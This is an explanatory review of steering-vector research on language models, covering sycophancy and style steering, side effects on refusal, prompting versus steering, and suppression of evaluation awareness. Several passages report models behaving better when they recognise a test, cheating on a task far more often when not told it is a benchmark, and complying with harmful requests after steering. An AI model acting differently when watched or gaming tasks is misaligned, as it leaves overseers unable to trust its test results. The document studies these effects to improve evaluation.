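Raj had the steered models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behavior, without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
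| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both made the models hallucinate slightly more, which looks more like general damage than control over a trait. The differences are small, though, and Raj didn't check the judge against human raters.

The table may also understate the damage, because Raj removed prompts before judging if Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens. This happened in 7 of 24 answers with the refusal vector subtracted and in 5 of 24 with the hallucination vector added. A multiple-choice test would not reveal this failure.

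A steering vector can lose strength when the subject of the questions changes, even if the format stays multiple choice. Raj extracted sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Vectors that had a clear effect on their own subject typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the persona vector method to extract vectors for 36 writing styles from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector on short questions, such as how to make good coffee, and required an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. Formal tone, informal tone and step-by-step structure worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format worked badly. The styles that worked tend to be close to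 how the models already write and to affect the whole text.

When the same vectors steered summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Section headings and second-person narration transferred badly in both models, although tweet style became stronger. Some of the loss may come from the comparison itself, because Subbiah and colleagues had picked each setting for its high score on short questions and used a different judge and scale for the summaries and emails.

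Steering toward two styles at once weakened them further, lowering their average score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. With four styles, most methods produced little or no sign of them.

Geometry explains part of this. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector twice as long, since √4 = 2, so each must be halved to keep the total push the same as for one style. The method that kept the text most coherent averages the vectors instead, which cuts each one to a quarter. This helps explain why the text became more coherent with each added style while the styles faded. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the overall strength as the number of styles grows, which would mean retuning it for every combination.

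### Can steering one behavior weaken refusal?

Steering toward one behavior can change how a model responds to harmful requests, even if the vector has no obvious connection to safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six chat models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some vectors made the models comply with harmful requests more often, and others less often. For plainly worded requests, the change was typically under 15 percentage points.

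A steering vector's side effect on compliance depended more on its overlap with the model's refusal direction than on the meaning of the behavior it targeted. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction increased compliance, and those that pointed partly along it reduced compliance. In the test with the clearest effects, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, but only 2% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the overlapping part of each vector consistently made the side effect smaller, which is good evidence that the overlap causes it.

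Raj's much weaker correlation for other pairs of behaviors doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Raj included layers where steering barely affected the other behaviors, while Li and colleagues focused on layers where steering worked. Refusal may also be unusually easy to disturb.

The side effect was larger in the bigger Qwen2.5 models, although they complied less often before steering. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. But they didn't control for relative steering strength, so the larger models may have been steered more strongly. If the trend holds after controlling for this, a large model could be hard to steer toward a chosen trait and still lose its refusals easily.

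### Does prompting work better?

Asking a model to behave differently is simpler than changing its activations, and it often works better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two approaches on lists of 500 concepts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is

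score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. This scoring heavily penalizes steering that expresses the concept but ruins the answer. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
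|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Prompting doesn't use a layer, but its scores vary slightly between columns because each column has its own list of concepts. The prompting score is about 50% higher in the larger model than in the smaller one, while the score for difference in means is hardly higher. Better instruction following in the larger model would help prompting but not steering. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the concepts came from sparse autoencoder features, many of which concern particular words rather than traits.

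The same difference-in-means method was among the best for detecting concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.929 for asking a language model. This is further evidence that a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering.

The comparison is closer for personality traits, on which steering scored slightly higher than prompting in Bas and Novak's tests.

Steering may have a clearer advantage when an instruction would interfere with the test. For example, telling a model that nobody is testing it could make it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

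### Steering a model to act as if it is in real use

To check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, developers can suppress its evaluation awareness and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, as quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions).

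The model may have behaved worse because it no longer detected that it was being tested, but steering could also have weakened its refusals directly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests without steering and in 9% with evaluation awareness suppressed. If random vectors of the same length raise the rate to 8%, only 1 of the 4 extra percentage points is specific to the awareness vector. That point could still come from the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, so researchers should also remove the overlap and check whether the increase remains.

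Results from open models show why such controls matter. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of steering test awareness on harmful tasks varied by model. In Qwen3, steering toward unawareness doubled the rate at which the model carried out such tasks. If steering toward awareness also raised the rate there, general damage would be a likely explanation, as with the hallucination vector in Raj's experiment.

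Models don't always behave better when they believe they are being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when they think there will be no real consequences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Suppressing this awareness could therefore make a model look safer or less safe, depending on how it responds to tests.

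Compliance also varies with the kind of test the model's reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where Qwen3-32B's reasoning describes a test of its ability to follow instructions from cases where it describes a test of its boundaries. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the first kind of case under every steering condition in the study. If the rates were 70% and 40%, for example, steering that changed the mix from 50:50 to 80:20 would raise overall compliance from 55% to 64%, even if the model's reasoning described a test just as often as before.

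It is also hard to confirm that steering has removed a model's awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving, so counting such remarks could miss awareness that a model doesn't express. A probe along the steering direction doesn't solve this, because subtracting the steering vector automatically lowers the probe's score. A better check would be to train a separate probe on later layers and see whether it can still tell tests from real use.

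*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids much of this uncertainty by building a model whose behavior in evaluations and in deployment is known. The researchers trained it to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations. A steering vector then made it write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that the method can work. But type hints are harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would reveal hidden misbehavior without also weakening refusals.

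Prompting can test the opposite change, by telling a model that it is in an evaluation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one task, chosen for the effect that the added line had. But it suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested, so its test results could understate how often it cheats in real use.

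### Which sizes and training stages are missing?

There is little public evidence on how model size changes what happens when developers suppress evaluation awareness. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many parameters its Claude models have, so it's unclear what size of model the Opus 4.6 result applies to. The later Mythos 5.1 card includes no steering test in its analysis of internals, which uses a tool that translates activations into written explanations.

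The evaluations and the analysis of internals in the Mythos 5.1 card also don't compare a base model with its versions after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations on the final version, but took the activations for the analysis of internals from an early snapshot.

The open-model studies leave similar gaps. Raj's study and the one by Subbiah and colleagues tested only post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, but measured effects on safety rather than the largest gain steering can produce within a limit on how much ability the model loses. None of the three studies tested base models, so they can't show whether post-training makes steering more or less damaging.
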